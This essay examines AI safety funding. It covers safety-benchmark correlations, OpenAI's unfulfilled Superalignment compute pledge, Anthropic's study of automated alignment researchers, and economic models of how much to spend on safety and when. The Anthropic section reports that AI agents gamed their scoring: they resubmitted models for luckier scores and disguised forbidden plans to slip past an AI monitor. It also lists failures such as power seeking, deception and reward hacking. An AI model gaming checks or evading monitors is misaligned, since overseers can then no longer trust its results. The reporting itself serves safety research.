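The 2024 study covers models that are now very old, but later research also finds that the relationship depends on the test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether it acted safely. The correlation between scores on R-Judge and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when the researchers gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records.

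The second correlation had been 0.85 with only nine models. An apparent conflict between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, also disappeared with 18. A safety test's correlation in a small group of models can therefore easily be misleading. R-Judge's official score has a worse problem. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models.

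Other new tests of what models do find that more capable models are not automatically safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities, finds only a weak relationship with general capability. It measures general capability with a ranking based on people's votes for the answers they prefer, a kind of ranking that Ren and colleagues had classed as a test of alignment. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores range from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A difference this large suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, though it doesn't show which choices matter or what developers gave up by making them.

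Wang and colleagues also found that, across 21 models, those with more knowledge did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). The result is exploratory, but it is a reason not to count on greater capability to fix dangerous behaviour.

### What a funder can learn from a correlation

None of these correlations shows that safety funding increased capability. If a company trained five models of increasing size and did no safety research, the larger models would know more and so do better at both mathematics and TruthfulQA. The correlation between the two tests would be 1, but compute would have caused both improvements. For a funder, a high correlation is mainly evidence that ordinary progress may improve the test score without a grant, so the grant's counterfactual effect could be small.

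A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that safety research has no side effects. Resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with capability in the 2024 study, but a chatbot that is harder to trick is easier to sell. Critics of RLHF worry mainly about this commercial effect, which comparing test scores can't detect.

Experiments on a single model are more informative. TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability across models, but InstructGPT's score doubled without any increase in the model's size, so the improvement must have come from the extra training. A funder could ask every grantee to apply a new method to a fixed model and report the change in both capability and safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule once a test becomes popular, but a funder can make it a condition of payment.

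The funder would still have to judge whether companies were about to do the work themselves. Companies have good reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but much weaker reasons to study failures that might appear only in future systems or to publish a safeguard that rivals could use. A grant for such work is therefore likely to add more. It is also less likely to speed up sales, though the funder can't rule this out, since few people in 2017 expected a method tested on Atari games to help produce a product as popular as ChatGPT.

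Safety research can be worth funding even if it speeds up AI somewhat. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is due in ten years and a safeguard against it six months later. A grant that brings the safeguard forward by a year and the dangerous AI forward by two weeks would put the safeguard in place more than five months before it is needed. If the research only makes chatbots more pleasant, it brings the dangerous AI forward by two weeks without speeding up the safeguard.

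## OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's automated researchers

RLHF works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In July 2023, OpenAI warned that people would not be able to judge the answers of AI systems much smarter than themselves. It started a team called Superalignment to solve this problem within four years and promised it a large amount of compute. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did some safety research themselves. Both companies were trying to use compute to make AI safer, but OpenAI's attempt ran into trouble as soon as the team asked for the compute.

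### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the company's compute pledge in two ways. In one passage, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take to mean that the compute was for the team. In another, it says it will spend the 20% over four years on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with the new team as its main bet and many other teams contributing. The second version lets OpenAI count other teams' work, though apparently not work on making current products safer, which the announcement lists separately.

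Neither version commits OpenAI to using 20% of the compute it would acquire later, and its compute was growing fast. If it doubled every seven months, using a fifth of the July 2023 capacity for alignment for the whole four years would take only about 0.8% of all the compute OpenAI used in that time.

OpenAI aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The company then planned to scale up this research with large amounts of compute, instead of relying only on hiring more people. To make the system trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge difficult work, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its methods caught them.

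### What the team received

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more.

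Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

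One of the sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. If total compute doubled every seven months, alignment would have received about 12% of the compute OpenAI used between July 2023 and May 2024 under the first reading, and about 3% under the second. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from 2026, reports that the team got 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is less than either of those readings implies, but OpenAI could still have planned to provide most of the compute near the end.

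OpenAI has never accepted that it broke the promise. In July 2024, five senators asked in a letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024) whether the company would honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised to keep upholding the commitment over several years. In its reply, OpenAI added that the compute had always been for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman repeated the commitment on social media.

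The announcement's second version partly supports this defence because it mentions other teams. But "safety work across the company" could include adjusting how politely ChatGPT responds to particular requests, and the announcement had described such work as additional. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as it now interprets it. Outsiders would need OpenAI's compute records and a definition of alignment research to check whether it does.

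There is also an argument for closing the team. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI moved the researchers into its main research organisation after the resignations. People who work alongside the builders of a new model can learn about its problems sooner and change how it is trained. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted more testing of models under development and less theorising about future ones. Holmes still thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority. A separate team can at least notice when it doesn't get what it was promised, whereas 25 people spread across a large company have no shared budget to defend.

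### What the research achieved

In the team's best-known paper, from December 2023, a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The researchers could study this setup immediately because they had both models. Kahn's source said the shortage of compute kept the team from trying more ambitious ideas.

The team never received most of the pledged compute, so the pledge is a poor test of whether compute improves safety. The rejected requests show that the researchers thought they could use more, but not what they would have discovered. If researchers and experiments are close to perfect complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 25 people might soon have run out of useful ways to use 12% of a leading company's compute. If the two are good substitutes, the lost research could have been substantial.

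### Staff and money

The field that could absorb such resources is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people (counting two half-time workers as one) do technical safety research and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author counted organisations that focus on the safety of very general AI or contribute significantly to it. One reader thought the list left out dozens of organisations. *Safety Research & Resources* cites a higher estimate, "several thousand people", which includes more researchers at universities and large AI companies.

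The growth is also uncertain. The number of non-technical workers would have to grow by 71% a year to go from 100 to 500 in three years, but Longterm Wiki, which uses the same headcount, gives a rate of only 30% since 2020. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from finding organisations that already existed. Companies can also change the total quickly by reassigning people. If all of the 100 or more employees whom Anthropic moved to security and alignment did technical safety research, they would add at least a sixth to the 2025 estimate.

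Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. This excludes safety spending by companies and governments, which may be much larger. One percent of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 would be about 60 times the philanthropic total. An AI company's decision about how to divide its compute can therefore matter more than the whole philanthropic budget.

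### Why more money may not help quickly

Charities and governments could give much more, but the field may not be able to use it well straight away, because new researchers need experienced supervisors. Longterm Wiki estimates that moving one person into AI safety costs $5,000–40,000, depending on the training programme. If 100 of the 600 technical researchers could each supervise two newcomers a year, training those 200 people would cost at most $8 million. Another $8 million would attract applicants whom nobody had time to teach, at least until some of the newcomers could supervise others.

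A funder can partly get around this by hiring experienced researchers from other areas of AI. In its announcement, OpenAI appealed to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. But companies compete for the same people, and someone who is good at making models more capable may not recognise a promising safety question.

Researchers also need access to the right models. Outsiders can download small models and experiment on them, but only a few employees of a leading company can study its next model before it is finished. Researchers need problems that are clear enough to work on, too. They can measure how often a model gives in to a user who insists that a wrong answer is right. It is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well in a situation that its developers could not imagine, so a new grant might pay for years of work without anyone being able to tell whether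 it was succeeding.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has been trying to relax the first of these limits by using AI agents as researchers. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, the same kind of problem as in OpenAI's December 2023 paper. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

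Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten common kinds of bad behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
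| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
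| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Researchers already had several tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues chose a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for the agents to improve, and then ran the following process:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and proposed training methods. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards.
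3. Two AI monitors compared the paper with the code and checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agents could not use test data or have the small model imitate a stronger one.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents saw one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

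share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents' goal was to maximise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which means multiplying the shares together and taking the corresponding root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. If it didn't help at all on one test, its overall score was zero.

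A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A drop counted as clear only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the new score lay below the original model's, so a small loss of capability could be missed.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method for every failure also improved the model's result on a test withheld from the agents. Chen and colleagues then tried the leading methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. They also tested the improved models with Petri, a program that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are the most convincing evidence, because the researchers hadn't used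 Petri to choose between methods. When the agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Anthropic's team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

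The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The five agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. At about $4 per agent per hour, that cost roughly $130 in AI fees. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so their ideas could have cost about $5,100 per failure.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people had only one attempt, while the agents saw their scores and adjusted their ideas about 150 times per failure. The scoring made this a serious handicap because a human proposal that worked well on three tests but not on a fourth got zero, and its author never found out. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

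Trying 150 methods also makes the highest score more likely to be inflated by luck. If all 150 were equally good, and random variation in each score had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

Anthropic's summary says the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for six human ideas. This comparison is another reason to be careful, because the 20% is an average over good and bad ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. If both statements are right, the best human proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap, even though the person who wrote it never saw a result. A fairer test would give human researchers the same chips, scores and 48 hours, or compare both sides on equal budgets. People might still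 lose, since they would have much less time to try different versions.

### The case for replacing researchers with compute

The experiment makes OpenAI's original plan look more realistic than it did in 2023. A company could use a large compute allocation to run thousands of automated researchers without first hiring people to supervise them. Running 1,000 agents for a year at $4 an hour each would cost about $35 million, less than a third of the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. The chips for their experiments would add to that cost.

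The agents didn't seem to need a person to choose their approach. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose for themselves in another 30, and the results were similar.

They also tested whether a model could improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests of the ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If this continued to work, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

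The last result makes the agent look better than it is, because the agent was targeting exactly the failures that the test measured, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others. The two models are also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger successor.

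The agents were also less independent of people than they appeared, because every run began with a survey of human research and people had built the tests. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. This was only one run, but it suggests that the agents were mainly good at improving ideas people had already published.

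This could still save experienced researchers a lot of work. But after the first few hundred attempts at a familiar problem, more agents may add little. The field would then need new problems and tests, and the agents have not yet shown that they can supply them.

### Measurable failures are the easy part

Chen, Wen and Kirchner titled the Anthropic blog version of the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader claim than the paper's title, which is limited to "well-characterized" failures. This restriction matters because the agents need a score to improve, and some dangerous behaviours may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

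Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. An agent can make up to 96 attempts in 48 hours if each method takes half an hour to train and test, but only one if the failure takes two days to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is often easier to get.

Many safety questions also depend on judgement, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it has far more freedom. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could go badly wrong on such questions even if the agents are honest. They could produce a persuasive safety case containing a mistake that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The company would then build the next system falsely believing it was safe, which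 could be worse than knowing it had no solution.

More AI reviewers may not catch the mistake. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing it. If ten reviewers make independent errors, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance may still be 50%. Human researchers share blind spots too, but people with different training and incentives are probably less alike than copies of a model.

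Chen and colleagues agree that hard-to-check research is more dangerous to automate, and they chose their ten failures partly to avoid that problem. Their success on those failures is therefore weak evidence against Bowkis's argument. In the earlier experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering but failed to write an acceptable research paper, which is another reason not to assume that agents can handle open-ended safety work.

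### Who checks the results

Human checking can become a bottleneck, as it did for pull requests. The agents in Anthropic's study produced 1,601 methods. If an experienced researcher spent two hours reading each one, it would take about 3,200 hours and cost about $480,000 at the rate Anthropic paid. Reliable tests make most of this reading unnecessary, because people only need to examine the few methods with the best scores. In research without such tests, somebody has to read much more to find out which results are good.

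The checkers also have to look for cheating. Anthropic's AI monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and Anthropic didn't report any of them as a winning method.

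These agents often wrote down what they were doing, which made the cheating easier to find. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not write it down. Money can pay for better monitoring and independent replication, but both also need skilled people. Anthropic has at least released its software, so researchers without a stake in Claude's reputation can repeat the small-model experiments.

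### The safety tax

The same software could speed up capability research if someone replaced the safety tests with programming or mathematics tests. AI companies already use agents for such research, so releasing the software may not speed it up much. Still, automation reduces the relative effort needed for safety only if it helps safety research more than capability research.

One way to think about this is as a "safety tax", the extra investment a developer has to make for its AI to be safe as well as capable. Suppose a company spends 20% of its research budget on safety and 80% on capability, which happens to be enough. AI then makes each dollar of capability research ten times as productive, but each dollar of safety research only twice as productive. To keep the original balance, the company needs

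s ÷ (1 − s) = (20 ÷ 80) × (10 ÷ 2) = 1.25

where s is the new share of the budget for safety. The answer is 56%. If the two gains were reversed, the company would need less than 5%. The calculation assumes that safety must grow in proportion to capability, which may be wrong, but it shows why a fixed pledge of 20% could become far too small or unnecessarily large.

Capability research will probably benefit first, because it is easier to score. Measuring whether a program runs faster is simple, but deciding what would make a future system safe can require philosophical judgement. Safety research might eventually lose this disadvantage, since an AI that understood safety well enough could judge research without a simple score, or design better tests.

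The tax may therefore be highest when AI is somewhat more capable than people. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a global disaster and are easier for companies to stop. By the time systems are far more capable, researchers may have used AI to find reliable ways of building them safely. In between, AI could be superhuman at improving algorithms but still poor at alignment. Its uneven abilities could instead favour safety in that period, but a developer would be unwise to count on it.

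A company that raised its safety spending to 56% while its rivals stayed at 20% would probably fall behind them, so agreement between companies could matter as much as anyone's budget. Funders can try to reduce this safety tax in advance by paying for what automated safety research lacks. Chen and colleagues suggest developing ways to predict new failures before a model is trained, estimate the chance of very rare ones, and turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Most of this work still requires people who know what to look for, but it would let automated researchers work on more of the safety problem.

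## Jones's calculation of how much to spend on AI safety

A company can work out how much safety research it needs to keep pace with its capability research, but that doesn't show how much safety is worth to everyone else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases his calculation on what people would pay to stay alive. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI (he examines whether they should in a separate model) and considers only the danger that it kills everyone.

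### The choice between consumption and survival

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ and otherwise does no harm. Safety spending lowers δ. People choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ) × V

where u(c) is the value of consumption during the period and V is the value, discounted to today, of the life they would have afterwards. At the best choice, a dollar does equal good in either use:

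u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the value of consuming one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, times the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule:

x ÷ c = η × δ × L

Here η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, counted as positive when spending lowers the risk, and L is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

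American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety regulations. If people will pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, for example, 100,000 of them together pay $10 million to prevent one death. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so L is about 180. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk and suggests that η is at least 0.01. The rule then gives

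0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal". Jones later published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with the same main conclusions.

### The full results

The elasticity isn't really a constant, because it changes with the amount people spend. Jones therefore assumes a curve for the risk that remains after people have spent G years' worth of GDP on safety:

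δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the share of this avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove. At baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 0.5, so spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones then calculates the best share of GDP to spend every year until the danger arrives:

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
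|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk was anywhere from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was tiny or spending would barely reduce it. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

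The average of 8.1% is not itself a recommendation, because each simulation calculates the best amount for someone who knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A government knows neither, and the best amount for it to choose may differ from the average.

Only the last row of the table gives weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. This makes the case easier for a democratic government to accept, because the government only has to count the lives of its own voters.

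### Ten years of lost consumption

The spending Jones calculates seems too high given the value he places on life. At baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten fewer years people have left to live when the danger arrives. The reduction in risk is therefore worth about 0.4 years of consumption, so people would pay about four times what they gain.

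The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but in his equation he compares it with the whole ten-year sacrifice as if that lasted only one year. In his introduction, he spreads the cost properly, saying that removing a 1% risk completely is worth a little more than a year's income, so people might pay 5–10% of income a year for 10 to 20 years. It can't also be worth paying 15.8% a year for ten years to remove only a third of that risk.

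Correcting this has the same effect on the baseline as making the risk ten times smaller. The first dollar of safety spending then returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. The simple rule's figure of 1.8% is correct for a single year of spending, but over ten years it becomes about 0.18% a year, or $56 billion a year for the United States.

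The case for large spending can still hold after the correction, but not at the cautious 1% risk that made it striking. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those guesses can still justify spending around a tenth of GDP. At a 1% risk, valuing one future generation as Jones does would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP.

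### How much risk money can remove

All these answers depend on ξ, the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones has no measurement of ξ. He assumes it is 50% in the baseline and varies it uniformly between 0% and 99% in the simulations, so they also assume an average effectiveness of about 50%. In slides from August 2025, he calls the argument from the value of life incomplete until someone can say how effective the spending is.

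The table below shows how the answer changes as ξ falls, both in Jones's model and with all ten years of the sacrifice counted. The last column uses a risk of 5% because the corrected answer at 1% is usually zero.

| Share of avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | Jones's model, risk of 1% | Ten years counted, risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 1.5% |
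| 20% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

The best amount to spend changes little while ξ is high, because people need less spending when it is more effective. As ξ falls further, the amount drops quickly. It reaches zero when ξ is about 15% in Jones's model and about 28% in the corrected one, because spending that hardly lowers the risk isn't worthwhile even if the value of life is huge.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different method from Jones's but also concludes that the world spends far too little on safety. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which people give up part of their consumption every year, forever, and the risk disappears. This gives an upper limit on what to pay for complete safety, but doesn't show that complete safety is achievable.

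Nobody can infer ξ from current spending either. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a charity that funds such work, puts safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Annual American GDP is about $31 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as much. Even if researchers knew what last year's grants had achieved, they would have to guess how quickly returns diminish as spending rises to that level.

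For a funder, the returns to the first few billion dollars matter much more. Jones suggests in his slides that $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. With life valued at 120 years of consumption, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. On Jones's curve, it lowers a 1% risk by only about 0.001 points. But the curve may badly underestimate the effect of early spending, since it assumes that the first $100 billion has almost the same effect as the hundredth $100 billion. If the first $100 billion cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit would be nearly 40 times the cost. So someone could reject Jones's 15.8% and still want the world to spend hundreds of times more than it does.

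In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI safety. That would be about $280 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate of the safety field. It would be many years before safety research could use that much money. Slowing down AI could cost that much, because the cost would include the output society gave up by waiting. Jones lists a slowdown as a possible strategy, along with concentrating on specialised AI for fields such as medicine.

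### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for the model from the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity. He suggests that if Americans gave up that much to reduce a 0.3% risk, they should be willing to give up a comparable amount to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts consider at least as large.

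Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. The length matters because, at the same rate, a 1% risk would justify losing about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if spread over a decade. An earlier study by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow concluded that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. But that figure measures willingness to pay for complete protection, not for a programme that might not work.

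People also knew far more about how to avoid Covid-19 than they do about how to avoid harm from AI. Staying at home made people less likely to catch the virus, and researchers could count infections and deaths to see which measures helped. People may have no similar way to protect themselves from AI, and researchers may have no deaths to count until it is too late.

Much of the protection during the pandemic also went to the people who took the precautions. A person who cancelled a restaurant booking lowered her own risk, so she had a reason to do it even if nobody else did. If she pays for AI safety research, nearly all the benefit goes to other people. So the fact that people accepted a 4% loss doesn't show that they would vote for a tax of that size to fund AI safety.

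The comparison is better as an answer to the objection that losing several per cent of GDP is unthinkable, since rich countries have accepted such a loss to address a much smaller danger than extinction. Whether they should accept one for AI still depends on what the spending would achieve.

### Spending now or later

Jones's model has only one period, so it can't show when in the decade to spend the money. A charity could pay for safety research today, or invest its money and pay for more research later. If its investments earn 8.5% a year, it can buy 8.5% more research by waiting a year. But the research helps only if it is finished by the time advanced AI arrives.

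Suppose that AI arrives during the year with probability p, and that a dollar of research does equal good whenever someone spends it, as long as it comes in time. Waiting a year is better only if

(1 − p) × 1.085 > 1

which means that p has to be below 7.8%. If p is the same every year, the charity should wait when the median date for AI is more than about eight and a half years away, and spend when it is closer. Diminishing returns make such an extreme policy unwise, because a charity that spends everything in one year soon runs out of good projects. It does better to spread the spending out and move more of it forward when it expects AI sooner.

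In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Michael Dickens built a model to check this intuition. Its donors decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will arrive or how much research will be enough. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend their remaining money on other good causes.

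If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the donors' money a year. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year afterwards. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI hasn't arrived.

Even 5% is a modest rate for people who think they may have ten years to prevent extinction. The rate is low partly because Dickens gives value to the money left over. A commenter objected that if safe AGI leads to an enormously better future, a charity's remaining savings hardly matter, and donors should simply maximise the chance of survival. An earlier version of the model maximised only that chance, and the best policy was to spend much faster, sometimes everything at once. Dickens kept the later version because expecting AGI sooner led to faster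 spending even when money had other uses.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's model

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a more detailed model the following year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement (a network of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible) has set aside for AI risk. They put this at about $4 billion. The funder can save money or spend it on two things: safety research, R, and influence over the companies developing AGI, I. Leaving out some complications, the main equations are

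yearly change in money = r × M − x_R − x_I

yearly change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

where M is the money, r is its rate of growth, and x_R and x_I are spending on research and influence. Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much new research, and 3% of the existing research goes out of date each year. Influence follows a similar equation, but half of it fades in less than three years and it becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

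Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparation needed for an even chance and l sets how quickly preparation helps. This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation does little when success is very unlikely, most when the chances are about even, and little again when success is almost certain. The computer then looks for the spending plan with the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

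Cook and Corlouer call the problem easy, medium or hard if the world would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success had AGI arrived in 2022. The table gives the best average annual spending up to 2030, as a share of the funder's money. The figures in brackets are the improvement in the model's measure of success over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
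|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–6.5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer thought that funders were spending at most 3% a year. The best plan was usually 5–15% better than spending only what the investments earn. The improvements are proportional, so a 39% improvement would turn a 20% chance of success into about 28%. When Cook and Corlouer let nearly all the assumptions vary, with only a few samples, the best fixed rate was just 4–6% a year, and the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

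Shorter timelines change the advice most when the problem is hard. With a median date of 2050, the funder should mostly save, because a little preparation hardly raises the chance of success, and a larger sum later could reach the range where each unit of preparation helps more. A unit adds about six and a half times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%. With a median of 2030, there is no time to save, so the funder should spend about a third of the money every year. This still improves the chance of success only slightly, because the funder probably can't do enough in time.

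The inputs are much less reliable than the mathematics. Cook says he thought about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model assumes that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year and that this growth would later slow to 8.5%. More than half of the $32 billion in its estimate of the movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. A funder who waits may lose the money before spending it, which is itself a reason to spend sooner.

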